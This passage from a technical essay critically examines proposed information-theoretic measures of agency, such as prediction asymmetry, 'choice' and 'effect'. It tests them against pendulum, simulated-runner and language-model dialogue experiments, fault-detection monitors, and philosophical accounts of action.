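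*From Prediction to Self* (2026) reports a very small-scale comparison of this kind. A network predicted four streams of data, and its own action altered one of them. In a control group, random noise with matching statistics altered that stream instead. When the researchers disconnected the action, the acting networks recovered 74.8% of their earlier accuracy and the controls 57.2%. The better recovery is only indirect evidence that the acting networks had learned which changes they caused. By the three conditions, however, the controls would rank higher. If S is the network's internal state, the acting networks score zero on both choice and effect, because their action was a fixed function of that state. The controls' noise would score above zero on both.

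The slow loop also alters the text it returns. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) observes that a word in a human text has to fit a continuation that doesn't adapt to it. In generated text, the model writes the continuation to fit whatever it has already written, even an odd choice. When the researchers inserted fluent generated passages into human text, the first human word after a passage was harder to predict than after random tokens. A model trained on generated text learns from the results of earlier models' actions, but mostly in text that was adapted to fit them. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems provides a faster and stricter loop.

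In 2026 some AI safety researchers went further and argued that a model's outputs, together with the tools that carry them out, already close the loop that active inference describes. On this view, an action is a prediction that becomes true because the system makes it. If a coding agent predicts that it will run the tests next, it writes the command and the tests run. Its prediction that the sun will rise is not an action, because the sun would rise anyway. The definition needs refinement, since a prediction that the tests will pass may also come true because the agent makes it, but the tests passing is a consequence rather than an action.

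Evidence for this view would have to come from the model's predictions about itself. A researcher would check whether these predictions are accurate, then alter one, for instance by editing the model's internal activations, and see whether the behaviour changes to match. The word-pair generator doesn't predict its own behaviour beyond the next word, so the researcher would have nothing to alter. A language model with greedy decoding could pass the test even though H(A|S) is zero, meaning that S fully determines A.

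## What does a gap between forward and backward prediction show?

Hafez and colleagues take a gap between forward and backward prediction as a sign that something is intervening in the world. Other researchers have measured gaps that sound similar but compare different things, such as a film with its reverse, or an agent with an onlooker. Theorists of living systems use "interactional asymmetry" to mean that an organism, more than its surroundings, drives the exchange between them. A finding about one of these gaps often doesn't apply to the others.

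### What ΔH measures

High forward uncertainty, H_f, means that the same state and action can lead to different outcomes. Suppose a machine has a single button that rolls a fair die. H_f is log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, and backward uncertainty, H_b, is zero because every number follows the same button press. ΔH is therefore +2.58 bits.

High backward uncertainty, H_b, means that different states and actions lead to the same outcome. Suppose another machine has six levers that all ring the same bell, and someone pulls each equally often. Then H_f is zero, H_b is 2.58, and ΔH is −2.58.

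The trained HalfCheetah policies had an average ΔH of −0.56, so on balance they were more like the levers than the die. Hafez and colleagues read the figure this way in the February paper, but they misread its sign in the companion paper on reinforcement learning. There they explain it by saying that an agent's committed actions are easier to reconstruct than the environment's noisy responses are to predict, an explanation that would fit a ΔH of +0.56.

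The companion paper outlines a controller, not yet tested, that would filter the agent's observations when the problem is mainly in H_f and damp its actions when the problem is mainly in H_b. An engineer who relied on the paper's mistaken reading of the sign of ΔH would apply the wrong remedy.

### The direction of time

A film of a breaking glass looks wrong in reverse. Physicists call such a process irreversible and measure how irreversible it is by its entropy production. In information terms, this is the average evidence, in bits per step, that a recording is running forwards.

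Suppose a pointer moves around three marks on a dial. Every second it steps clockwise with probability 0.9 and anticlockwise with probability 0.1. Someone who knows where it is now has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about where it will be next, and the same uncertainty about where it was before, since it probably came from the mark on the anticlockwise side. There is no action, so ΔH is 0.47 − 0.47 = 0.

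A film of the pointer still gives away its direction. A clockwise step is nine times as likely in the original as in the reversed film, so it provides log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, of evidence that the film is running forwards. An anticlockwise step provides 3.17 bits of evidence against. The average is

0.9 × 3.17 − 0.1 × 3.17 ≈ 2.54 bits per step

In ten steps the pointer will typically move clockwise nine times and anticlockwise once, which makes the odds about 43 million to one that the film is running forwards. Prediction is equally hard in both directions, as in any stationary loop without actions, but each direction needs a different rule. Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models*, argues that the same is true of human language.

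The coin wired to a light switch shows the opposite combination, so a system can have either kind of asymmetry without the other. For the coin, ΔH is −1 but entropy production is zero. The lamp's successive settings are independent coin flips, and the action only records whether two neighbouring settings differ, so a log of states and actions has the same statistics in either direction.

In *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models*, Sagawa (2026) extends entropy production from physics to language models. He takes the log-probability that a model assigns to a text and subtracts the log-probability it assigns to the same text in reverse. When he reversed the text token by token, the scores for GPT-2, a small and old model, mostly reflected the broken grammar. He then reversed only the order of the sentences, keeping each one intact.

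For this test, five newer language models each wrote 100 short stories in which one event led to the next, such as a glass slipping, falling and breaking, and 100 sets of unconnected facts. With the sentences reversed, GPT-2 tended to score the stories higher than the facts, whichever model had written them, and a larger model showed the same pattern. *Reversing the text is not reversing the path* (2026) disputes whether such a score is entropy production, arguing that the measure has no zero when applied to a fixed text. Even on Sagawa's reading, the score is meant to reflect the events in the story, and events like a glass falling and breaking can happen without anyone intending them.

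### Predicting text backwards

In theory, text is no harder to predict backward than forward. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens already read, and this product is the same in any reading order.

Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, illustrate this with the 81 equations in the multiplication table from 1 × 1 to 9 × 9. Someone reading a random equation forwards has log₂ 81, or 6.34, bits of uncertainty about the two factors and then none about the product. Someone reading it backwards has 5.07 bits of uncertainty about the product and then 1.27 about the factors, again 6.34 in total. If the factors are S and A and the product is S', ΔH is 0 − 1.27, or −1.27 bits. ΔH leaves out the uncertainty about whichever end the reader starts from, so it is nonzero even though the two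 totals are equal.

Papadopoulos and colleagues then trained pairs of models on the same real text, one to predict the next token and the other to predict the previous one. At 405 million parameters, the backward model's average error was 0.76% higher than the forward model's in English and 2.65% higher in French. The forward advantage appeared in all the languages tested and generally grew with model size and the amount of context the model could use, although the smallest English model, with 5 million parameters, did slightly better backwards. In 1951 Shannon found a similar gap in people, who felt that guessing the previous letter was much harder than guessing the next one but scored only slightly worse at it.

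Later experiments have mostly had similar results. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained models on neuroscience papers with the characters in reverse order. These models were worse than forward models at predicting text but just as good at telling real abstracts from altered ones.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) then proved in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* that reading order should make no difference, and criticised the earlier experiments, including their own, for comparing slightly different sequences. One complaint was that researchers had built new tokenisers for reversed text, although Papadopoulos and colleagues did so only as a check. When Luo, Xu and colleagues trained 27 new models under stricter controls, the forward models still did slightly better than the backward ones, and the gap widened with model size. Models trained on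 a scrambled order did much worse than both.

At a larger scale, Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LEDOM*, trained backward models of 2 and 7 billion parameters on 435 billion tokens. These learned more slowly than matching forward models and ended with higher error. Part of Yin and colleagues' explanation is that the text before a token is, on average, more informative about it than the text after it. That can't be right for the true probabilities, because the uncertainties add up to the same total in both directions, as the multiplication table shows, so the gap has to come from what the models manage to learn.

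Papadopoulos and colleagues offer a better explanation, that some relationships are easier to compute in one direction than in the other. They trained models on strings containing two prime numbers and their product. A perfect predictor would have 17.6 units of uncertainty about each string in either direction. The forward model learned to multiply, though imperfectly, and reached 22.2. The backward model stayed at about 30 because, to do better, it would have had to recognise products of primes and factor them.

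No agent takes part in these experiments, since the text is fixed before training starts and the model's predictions cannot change it. People wrote the natural text, and Papadopoulos and colleagues leave open whether such a gap could be a sign of life or intelligent processing in the source. But the prime numbers produce a large gap without a writer, because the arithmetic is hard to undo.

Yin and colleagues distinguish the training gap from a gap between prompts X and responses Y:

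H(Y|X) − H(X|Y) = H(Y) − H(X)

This is the identity for ΔH with the prompt in place of state and action. If responses are more varied than prompts, guessing the prompt from the response is easier than the reverse, and the gap is positive. The gap would be just as large if a person had written every response.

### An agent's advantage over an onlooker

When someone turns their head, the image of the room sweeps across their eyes, but the room doesn't seem to move. A standard explanation is that the brain predicts the change in the image using a copy of the command it sent to the muscles. An onlooker with the same image but no copy of the command would predict the change less well. Some researchers measure agency by the size of this advantage. Their measure compares two forward predictions and involves no backward inference.

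*From Prediction to Self* describes a small network whose action altered one of the data streams it was predicting. The network had two prediction modules. Both could read its internal state, but only one received its action. The paper defines "agency gain" as the error of the module without the action minus the error of the module with it. Receiving the action reduced the error by an average of 84% over five runs.

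Training the network to maximise agency gain directly had the opposite effect. The action settled at a nearly constant value, the module that wasn't given the action learned to allow for that value, and the other module's advantage disappeared. The paper notes that agency gain measures how useful it is to know how an action varies, so a network that pushed on its surroundings with constant force would score zero, however strong the force.

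The effect condition has the same weakness. The paper shows that agency gain approximates MI(A;S'|S) under certain statistical assumptions. When the action is a fixed function of the state, any gain arises only because the second module can't compute the action from the state.

To check for causation, the researcher replaced the action with zero in the first module's input, while the real action still affected the data. The module's error rose about seventeenfold. The paper describes this as an intervention on the action, but the researcher changed only the module's input. A weather forecaster who lost access to the barometer from the previous section would also make worse forecasts, although the barometer has no influence on the weather. In the experiment, the action did cause the change, but we know this because the researcher built the world that way.

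The network could also use its action to predict effects without keeping a readable record of having acted. Just after an action ended, a probe of the network's internal state detected the recent action in only 12.3% of cases. This rose to 56.5% when the researcher fed a running trace of recent actions back into the network. Each figure comes from a single run, but they suggest that predicting the effects of one's own actions and representing oneself as acting are separate abilities.

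A second model, in *Agency emerges from asymmetric access to motor information*, reduces the idea to two predictors with identical sensory input. One also receives the motor commands, and the "agency index" is the difference between their errors. The index is zero on average if both predictors receive the commands or neither does. A zero when both receive them is odd for a measure of agency, because the agent still acts the same way and its commands have the same effect on the sensory input.

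The model also covers the case where a command's effects arrive later than predicted. According to *Appendix A. Mathematical closure of agency definability*, when the delay is small, the informed predictor's error increases roughly with the square of the delay, while the other predictor's error is unchanged. Past a critical delay, the informed predictor does worse than the other and the index turns negative.

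For example, if successive commands are random and unrelated, and their effects have variance V, the uninformed predictor ignores them and has an error of V. The informed predictor, with the wrong timing, subtracts the effect of an unrelated command, so its error is 2V. If it could relearn how much weight to give the commands, it would learn to ignore them, and its error would also be V. The reversal therefore depends on the informed predictor continuing to use commands that no longer help.

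### Predictable outcomes from unpredictable moves

The best reason to connect agency with many causes leading to one outcome comes from expert play. In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky observes that he could not predict the moves of Garry Kasparov, one of the strongest chess players in history, against a weaker opponent, but could confidently predict that Kasparov would win. He compares Kasparov with an imitator who picks each move at random, using the probabilities an observer assigns to Kasparov's possible moves. The observer is equally uncertain about either player's next move, but would expect the imitator to lose. The two players differ in how their moves relate to the result.

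Knowing only that Kasparov won seems to leave backward uncertainty, since a vast number of games could have led to that result. But the three conditions don't capture the difference between Kasparov and his imitator, as a simpler example shows.

A courier delivers a parcel to a door five blocks east and five blocks north, taking one of the 252 shortest routes at random. A wanderer starts from the same corner and tosses a coin at each of ten corners to choose east or north. Let S be the starting corner, A the whole route and S' the final corner. For comparison, a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl from one of 16 equally likely starting points, and there is no action.

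| System | Choice, H(A\|S) | Effect, MI(A;S'\|S) | ΔH | Uncertainty about the outcome, H(S'\|S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | 7.98 | 0 | −7.98 | 0 |
| Wanderer | 10 | 2.71 | −7.29 | 2.71 |
| Ball in a bowl | 0 | 0 | −4 | 0 |

The wanderer meets all three conditions, but the courier fails the effect condition. Effect cannot exceed H(S'|S), the uncertainty about the outcome given the starting state, because an action cannot remove more uncertainty than there was. The courier always arrives, so this uncertainty is zero and its effect is too. In general, the more reliably an agent secures a particular outcome from a given state, the lower its maximum effect over the whole task.

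Hafez and colleagues could reply that they measure single steps. At a single corner, the courier's turn does affect where the courier will be next, so effect is above zero. But the wanderer scores higher on that measure too, at one bit per corner compared with the courier's average of about 0.8. Effect over the whole journey is also above zero if the courier has several possible addresses and the log leaves them out, because the observer then learns the destination from the route. With four equally likely addresses in different places, it would be two bits, but only because the observer didn't already know where the parcel was going.

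ΔH does little to distinguish the two walkers, since it is strongly negative for both. Only the last column separates them, and it is not one of the three conditions. It doesn't identify agents by itself either, because the ball scores the same as the courier.

### Why a ball in a bowl is different, if it is

Alex Flint's 2020 essay *The Ground of Optimization* defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, and continues to do so if something disturbs it along the way. The wanderer doesn't fit this definition, but the courier does if they still deliver the parcel when a closed street forces a detour.

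Flint accepts that a ball in a valley qualifies as an optimising system. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the slopes, and if someone pushes it partway up, it rolls back. He distinguishes it from more sophisticated systems by degree. One measure is robustness, or how many kinds of disturbance the system can withstand. The ball still reaches the bottom after a push, but a new ridge on the slope would stop it. Another measure is whether the system divides into a part that optimises and a part that it acts on, such as a robot and the vase it is moving.

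Flint's most useful measure here is whether a very small change would redirect the system to a different target. Changing one digit on the parcel's label sends the courier to another house, whereas moving the ball's resting place requires reshaping the bowl. This measure excludes the ball but not the thermostat, whose target changes with a slight turn of the dial. That isn't an error in Flint's account, since he was defining optimisation and not agency, but using it to define agents requires something more.

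In a 2018 essay called *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Daniel Filan argues that we have to look at how an object works inside to tell whether it is an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, so a definition based only on how well an object promotes some result would count the cap as an optimiser, which Filan thinks it plainly isn't. The cap doesn't search for ways to keep the water in, nor does the ball search for the bottom of the bowl. Flint can exclude the cap without looking inside, because a capped bottle doesn't gather up water that has already spilled, but he can't exclude the ball so easily.

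Filan's approach fits the compatibilist view that choosing means selecting an option because of an evaluation. It requires access to the mechanism, whereas the monitor proposed by Hafez and colleagues is designed to work without that access. Flint's approach doesn't require access either, but it needs disturbances, and a log of trouble-free deliveries may contain none.

The monitor could even penalise the ability that Yudkowsky and Flint describe. Hafez and colleagues treat high H_b as a failure because it means an observer cannot trace the outcome back to what the agent did. If the courier learned more routes to the same door, H_b would rise, and a large enough rise would set off the alarm.

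## What did the experiments measure?

Hafez and colleagues tested their measures on a double pendulum, a simulated runner and conversations between language models. They expected P to be close to its maximum of one half and ΔH to be close to zero when nothing acts. When something does act, they expected P to be lower and ΔH to differ from zero. The results matched both expectations.

| Experiment | Data | P | ΔH, bits |
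|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum | 600 simulations in two batches | 0.476 and 0.473 | 0.000 |
| HalfCheetah | 21 trained policies | 0.33 ± 0.02 | −0.56 ± 0.22 |
| Dialogue | 34 combinations of test, teacher and settings; 4,574 turns | 0.275 ± 0.029 | −3.10 ± 0.81 |

For the dialogues, Hafez and colleagues report only that ΔH was negative in every condition. The averages in the table come from the first version of Hafez and Nazeri's dialogue paper and cover 3,659 undisturbed turns.

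### The pendulum

As a calibration, Hafez and colleagues started the simulated pendulums from random positions, some with equal weights on the two rods and some with unequal weights. They recorded two angles and two speeds 1,000 times a second. They describe sorting each of the four measurements into 16 bins, which gives 65,536 possible combinations, and estimating entropies from windows of 300 samples, or 0.3 seconds. One batch had finer bins and longer windows than the other, but the paper lists only one set of bin and window settings.

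S and S' share 299 of the 300 values in a window, as they do for the runner, so without an action ΔH has to be close to zero. The largest ΔH in the results is about 0.0006 bits. A recording of share prices, or the pendulum's own samples in random order, would also give a value close to zero. The measurement could hardly have come out differently, so it cannot confirm that balance is a mark of physics without agency.

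The high P has an equally simple explanation. A pendulum barely moves in a thousandth of a second, so the next sample usually falls in the same cell as the present one. The hour hand of a clock gives nearly identical figures. Suppose a camera photographs a clock every 90 seconds, and someone logs only which of the twelve hours the hand is in. All twelve are equally common, so H(S) is 3.58 bits. The hand enters a new hour once in every 40 photographs, which makes H_f 0.17 bits. Then

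P = (3.58 − 0.17) / (3.58 + 3.58) = 0.476

and ΔH is zero. In the first batch of pendulums, H_f averaged 0.173 and P averaged 0.476. Those two figures imply an H(S) of about 3.6 bits, which is the variety of a dozen equally common cells. For the second batch the implied entropy is about 2.4 bits, or five to six cells.

Hafez and colleagues also conclude that P stays high when the motion is chaotic. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in starting position grow exponentially. The Lyapunov exponent measures the rate, and is positive when differences grow and negative when they shrink. The reported averages are −6.6 and −8.6, so on the usual reading most of these pendulums were not chaotic. Negative averages are also odd because the simulations kept energy constant to within 0.05%, and without friction, differences cannot shrink in every direction over the long run. The exponents may be on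 another scale, such as a logarithm, but Hafez and colleagues do not explain the sign. The minimum P reported for the second batch is also higher than the mean, so at least one of those two figures is wrong.

At this sampling rate, real chaos would hardly affect a prediction made one sample ahead. An error that doubled every tenth of a second would grow by only 0.7% between samples.

The difference between the pendulum's 0.48 and the runner's 0.33 is also less informative than it looks, because the runner's P has an extra term, H(A), in the denominator. Suppose the person logging the clock records every reading twice, as S and as A. The information shared with the next reading stays the same, the denominator grows by 3.58 bits, and P falls from 0.476 to 0.318. If A is instead the roll of a fair twelve-sided die unconnected to the clock, P is again 0.318 and ΔH becomes −3.58. The clock then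 has a P close to the runner's and a much larger asymmetry, although nothing has acted on it.

### The runner

For HalfCheetah, Hafez and colleagues trained 11 policies with SAC, the algorithm that rewards entropy, and 10 with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can change the policy. They stopped training after about 2 million steps for SAC and 1.5 million for PPO, froze the policies and ran each one for 50,000 steps. The SAC policies earned up to about twice as much reward as the PPO policies, but P averaged 0.33 and varied little. Hafez and colleagues take this as evidence that P captures the structure of the interaction rather than success at the task.

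It could also come from how Hafez and colleagues estimated the entropies. They estimated the probabilities from windows of 300 samples, far fewer than the number of possible combinations. With three bins for each number, the 17 measurements can combine into 129 million states and the six torques into 729 actions. They grouped the numbers by body part, but they don't make clear how the groups enter the final calculation. Even a single leg, with an angle and a speed for each of its three joints, has 729 possible states, 27 actions and 729 outcomes, which makes more than 14 million combinations.

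A running gait repeats, so the runner will use only a small part of this space. But suppose it never repeated a state, an action or an outcome within a window. Each of the three would then have 300 different values that occur once each, and an entropy of log₂ 300, or 8.23 bits. Since each state occurs only once, it appears to predict its outcome perfectly, and the shared information is also 8.23 bits. So

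P = 8.23 / (8.23 + 8.23 + 8.23) = 1/3

This would happen whatever the dynamics. Three columns of 300 unrelated serial numbers have a P of exactly one third.

The measure can't have been completely saturated in this way, because ΔH would then be zero, and the runner's ΔH was −0.56. P also changed when the researchers disturbed the runner, which couldn't happen if the measure were fully saturated. But partial saturation could produce both figures. If H(S) and H(S') were 7.5 bits each, H(A) were 7.2 and H(A|S) were 0.56, and no combination of state, action and outcome occurred twice in the window, P would be 0.33 and ΔH would be −0.56.

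Two remarks by Hafez and colleagues fit this explanation. They found the estimates unreliable with four bins instead of three, and the measures flat and uninformative when each bin held the same number of samples. Both changes would make repeated symbols rarer, so P would tend to stay near one third. But this is only a possible explanation, because Hafez and colleagues do not report H(S). It is probably right if H(S) was close to 8.23 bits in a typical window, but wrong if H(S) was 3 or 4 bits, since the gait was then repeating a lot.

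Three controls would help decide what these values reflect. The first is to pair each state and action with the outcome of another randomly chosen step in the same window. This destroys any real link between them, so P should fall sharply if it reflects the runner's dynamics and stay near one third if it reflects saturation. The second is to test a policy that picks its torques at random. If its P is also 0.33, the value does not depend on training. The third is to run the trained policies deterministically, so that the 17 measurements fix the torques. Any ΔH that remains must then come from the binning or from small changes in the entropy of the states.

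*Beyond Reward* (Hafez, Reid and Nazeri, 2026), the current version of the companion paper on reinforcement learning, reports none of these controls. It also doesn't state whether the frozen policies sampled their actions or took the preferred one each time. Stable-Baselines3, the software library used, allows either. This affects the verdict on agency because Hafez and colleagues' evidence for choice is that SAC and PPO policies are random. If the policies ran deterministically, choice and effect were both zero given the full observation. The measured asymmetry would then come from coarse records, like the thermostat's 0.33 bits, which came from a rounded log.

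### A robot arm before and after training

An earlier experiment by the same group comes closer to comparing random and trained behaviour. In *Mutual Information Tracks Policy Coherence in Reinforcement Learning*, Reid, Hafez and Nazeri (2025) followed a simulated robot arm while it learned, with PPO, to move its gripper to a target. They divided the arm's distance from the target into 1,000 states and its commands into 343 actions. They added up their counts over 200,000 steps instead of 300, so their estimates are more reliable. They published the first four rows of this table, and the other three can be calculated from them.

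| Quantity | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| H(S), equal to H(S') | 3.39 | 4.44 |
| H(A) | 8.37 | 6.68 |
| MI(S;A) | 0.84 | 2.83 |
| MI(S,A;S') | 3.15 | 1.93 |
| Choice, H(A\|S) | 7.53 | 3.85 |
| ΔH | −7.53 | −3.85 |
| P | 0.21 | 0.12 |

At the start the arm moved almost at random. Its choice was 8.37 bits, close to the maximum of log₂ 343, or 8.42. It took about 450 steps to reach a target at first and about five by the end, while its choice and asymmetry both fell by about half in magnitude. The two are equal and opposite at both stages because H(S) and H(S') are the same, as the identity for stationary loops requires.

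Neither value of P is near one third. At the start P could not have exceeded 0.22, because H(A) was 8.37 bits and the shared information cannot exceed H(S'), which was 3.39 bits. These entropies depend partly on how finely Reid and colleagues divided the states and actions. Hafez and colleagues describe P as comparable across tasks, but the difference between 0.33 for a runner and 0.12 for an arm may be due more to the bins than to the machines.

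The arm results are also a problem for the later definition of intelligence. Hafez and colleagues define learning as an increase in MI(S,A;S'), the information that state and action carry about the outcome. For the arm, this rose from 3.15 bits to a peak of 3.46 and then fell to 1.93. By that definition, the arm had unlearned by the time it was good at its task. Reid and colleagues reasonably explain the drop by saying that the arm first explored widely and then settled on a few effective movements. Their counts are cumulative, so the figures for the end of training still include the clumsy early steps. They give detailed results for only one of the four runs, but report that the other three showed the same pattern.

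### The conversations

In the dialogue experiments, Llama 3.1 8B wrote replies of at most 150 tokens to Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o-mini or Gemini, in conversations of 85 to 200 turns. Some used a temperature of 0.7 and others a temperature of 0.1 with fewer candidate tokens. Hafez and colleagues calculated entropies from token frequencies. Here, H(S') measures how varied the tokens are in one of the teacher's messages, and H(S) measures the same thing for the entire conversation so far.

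One would expect a negative ΔH from the lengths of the texts alone. ΔH is H(S') − H(S,A), and if S' is a message of 50 tokens, its entropy cannot exceed log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits, even if no token repeats. The entropy of S, a conversation of several thousand tokens, could easily be 8 bits. Joint entropy is never lower than the entropy of either part, so H(S,A) would then be at least 8 and ΔH at most −2.4. ΔH would also be negative for a printed novel, though its text is not an agent, if S is everything up to page 200, A is the next paragraph and S' is the paragraph after that.

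It is also unclear what H(S,A) means for a conversation. Each time step in HalfCheetah has one state, one action and one outcome, so a researcher can count how often each combination occurs. A turn of conversation has perhaps 4,000 tokens of context, 100 of reply and 50 in the next message, and there is no natural rule for matching a token in one text with a token in another. Hafez and colleagues write H_f as H(S,A,S') − H(S,A) but do not specify the joint distribution used to compute either term.

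Hafez and Nazeri may have pooled the texts and measured the entropy of the combined token counts. Suppose the context has an entropy of 8.4 bits, the reply 6.5 and the next message 5.3. Adding a short reply or message to a long context hardly changes its token frequencies, so every pooled entropy is about 8.4. Then ΔH is 5.3 − 8.4, or −3.1, and P is 5.3 divided by the sum of the three entropies, 20.2, or 0.26. Both are close to the reported averages, although the calculation does not depend on whether either party was responding to the other. This is a guess at the method, and the match could be a coincidence.

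Context length may also explain why P declined over 200 turns in a test with a context window of 32,768 tokens and GPT-4o-mini as teacher. The correlation between P and the turn number was −0.26. Hafez and Nazeri interpret the decline as a gradual weakening of the connection between the two models. But H(S), which is in the denominator of P, tends to rise as a conversation takes in new words, and this could also lower P. In tests with shorter contexts, P held steady or rose slightly over a similar number of turns, which is compatible with both explanations.

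The February paper gives no value for MI(A;S'|S), the quantity that would bear most directly on agency. Hafez and Nazeri estimate it in their autumn 2026 revision, after sorting messages by meaning into two to four groups. As a control, which the earlier experiments lacked, they shuffle the replies 2,000 times among turns that began in the same state, and accept a result only if it is higher than 95% of the estimates from shuffled replies.

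The paper's simulations show why the control is needed. In short simulated records where the action had no influence, the estimated share of uncertainty it removed still averaged 0.07. Where the action did have an influence, the averages ranged from 0.10 to 0.26. Estimates of mutual information from limited data tend to be above zero by chance, so a positive estimate doesn't establish that the effect condition holds. The method also often misses real influence in short conversations. It detected real influence in only 14% to 24% of simulations with 23 to 39 turn-to-turn transitions, compared with 44% at 100 transitions and 84% at 250.

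### Finding faults

Among their practical results, Hafez and colleagues emphasise fault detection most. They disturbed each of the 21 runners in eight ways, such as adding noise to the observations or torques, pushing the body, and increasing gravity by 10%. Their monitor raised an alarm if P, ΔH, H_f or H_b moved more than three standard deviations from its normal average. It detected 89.3% of the disturbances, compared with 44.0% for a monitor based on reward. Its median delay was 42 windows, or about 2,100 steps, compared with 184 windows for the reward-based monitor.

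The comparison favours the new monitor because it has four chances to raise an alarm and the reward monitor has one. Hafez and colleagues give fairer figures in the companion paper, where each measure on its own had a detection rate between 69% and 73%, still well above the reward monitor's 44%. For the PPO policies, though, each measure shifted about as much as the reward did, so the advantage came from combining the measures.

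Neither paper gives a rate of false alarms, and it could be high. An alarm counted as a detection if it came at any time in the 36,000 steps after the disturbance began, enough for 120 non-overlapping windows. If the readings were independent and normally distributed, a single measure would cross its threshold by chance at least once in about 28% of undisturbed runs, and at least one of four independent measures would do so in about 73%. The four measures used here are closely related, since ΔH is H_f minus H_b, so the true figure should be lower. Running the monitor for the same length of time on healthy runners would show the actual rate. The number of runners is also uncertain. Hafez and colleagues say that they excluded five policies from this analysis because their rewards were unstable, but they report results for 21 policies and 168 trials, which is eight trials for each of the 21.

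In the dialogues, Hafez and Nazeri inserted contradictions, changes of topic and irrelevant remarks at five fixed turns. P and ΔH shifted significantly in all nine combinations of disturbance and teacher. Two existing methods, one that compares the meanings of messages and one that uses another model to grade the replies, also detected the disturbances in all nine. The new measures needed less computation but were no more sensitive here. The researchers obtained these results by comparing the disturbed turns with the first 30, which requires knowing in advance where the disturbances are, information a working monitor would not have.

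Hafez and Nazeri also report that H_b shifted in all nine cases and H_f in only one. H_f − H_b equals H(S') − H(S,A), and one more turn changes a long context very little, so most of the shift probably came from H(S'), the variety of tokens in a single message. The inserted messages were stock sentences, such as one beginning "That doesn't sound right". The researchers kept each message to about 40 words to control for length, but a program that measured only the variety of each message's vocabulary might also have detected them.

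Even a perfect detection rate would not be evidence of agency, because a fault alarm only needs a quantity that is steady when a machine works and changes when it breaks. The vibration of a washing machine, measured by a sensor, is one such quantity. The runner's alarm would work just as well if the normal value of P were 0.2 instead of 0.33. An engineer could attach the same monitor to the double pendulum, increase gravity by 10% and look for a shift in H_f. An alarm would show that gravity had changed, but not that the pendulum had been acting.

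## Must an agent have goals, norms or a boundary of its own?

Most people would say that a pendulum doesn't act, because it isn't trying to do anything. None of the three conditions requires an agent to be trying to do something. Philosophers of action, however, have mostly started from the question of what an action is for. Some of them also require an agent to have a boundary that doesn't depend on an observer to draw it.

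### Acting for a reason

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe described intentional actions as those for which it makes sense to ask "why are you doing that?" and expect a reason. In her example, a man pumps poisoned water into a house. If asked why he is pumping, he can say he wants to kill the people inside. If asked why he is making the pump click in a particular rhythm, he may say he hadn't noticed. The same arm movements pump the water and produce the clicks, so an event can be intentional under one description but not another.

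Donald Davidson, in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), added that the reason must cause the action. For him, a reason consists of a want and a belief about how to satisfy it. Someone who wants light and believes that the switch will provide it has a reason to flip the switch, but flips it for that reason only if the want and the belief cause the movement. Philosophers call this the standard theory of action.

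Davidson later found a gap in his causal account of action. In his example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His want and belief caused the movement, but he didn't let go intentionally. Davidson despaired of stating exactly how a reason has to cause an action for the action to be intentional.

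The coin wired to a light switch is not an agent on this theory. The lamp went off because the coin landed heads, which is a cause but not a reason. The three conditions can't distinguish the two, because they don't concern what produced the action. A person who had a good reason for every press, and happened to press in the same sequence, would score the same as the coin.

The theory is hard for animals to satisfy, though. Davidson thought that only creatures with language have beliefs, so a hunting cat would have no reasons and therefore perform no actions. Harry Frankfurt, in *The Problem of Action* (1978), proposed a less demanding condition, that the agent guides its movements while they happen. A spider walking across a table guides its legs in this way, and it can do so without reasons. If a boy moved its legs in the same way by pulling strings tied to them, the spider wouldn't be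 walking, because it wouldn't be guiding them.

Guidance doesn't require constant intervention. A driver coasting downhill who is happy with the car's speed and direction may touch nothing, but he is still driving, because he would brake or steer if he had to. If S is the traffic and A is what he does with the wheel and pedals, H(A|S) and effect are both zero in a log of an uneventful descent. The log omits what he would have done if he had needed to intervene, which makes up most of his guidance.

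Frankfurt also requires that the agent itself do the guiding. A person's pupils reliably adjust to light, but a mechanism inside the person guides the adjustment, rather than the person. We therefore have to know what the agent is before we can say whether it is guiding anything, and Frankfurt offers no general way to find out.

### Individuality, asymmetry and normativity

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), take up this problem. They belong to the enactive school, which explains minds through the activity by which living things maintain themselves. They set three conditions, each necessary and together sufficient:

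- Individuality: the system defines its own identity and so distinguishes itself from its surroundings.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is an active source of what passes between it and its surroundings.
- Normativity: it regulates this exchange by norms of its own, so that it can succeed or fail.

They apply these to five cases.

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
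| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming by means of its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The individuality requirement conflicts directly with the method of Hafez and colleagues, who accept any division into S, A and S' that yields data. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that an observer can also declare a table, a pen and a lamp to be one "workplace", although only the observer's interest holds them together. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would be an agent too and would need another observer, and so on without end. A cell needs no such observer because its own chemistry builds the membrane that separates it from the water. They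 say a robot usually counts as one thing only because someone bolted its parts together and finds the result useful.

The tremor is a serious counterexample to the claim that the three conditions of Hafez and colleagues are sufficient for agency. Let S be the position of the hand, A the next muscle contraction and S' the position that follows. The position doesn't fully determine the contraction, and the contraction moves the hand, so choice and effect are both above zero. If the tremor is steady, ΔH is negative as well. The tremor then has agency by these conditions, while a patient who holds the hand perfectly still scores zero on all three. On the enactive view, the tremor lacks anything it could fail at. Planets can't fail to follow the laws of nature either, but a bacterium that swims away from its food fails by the standard of its own survival.

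### Two kinds of asymmetry

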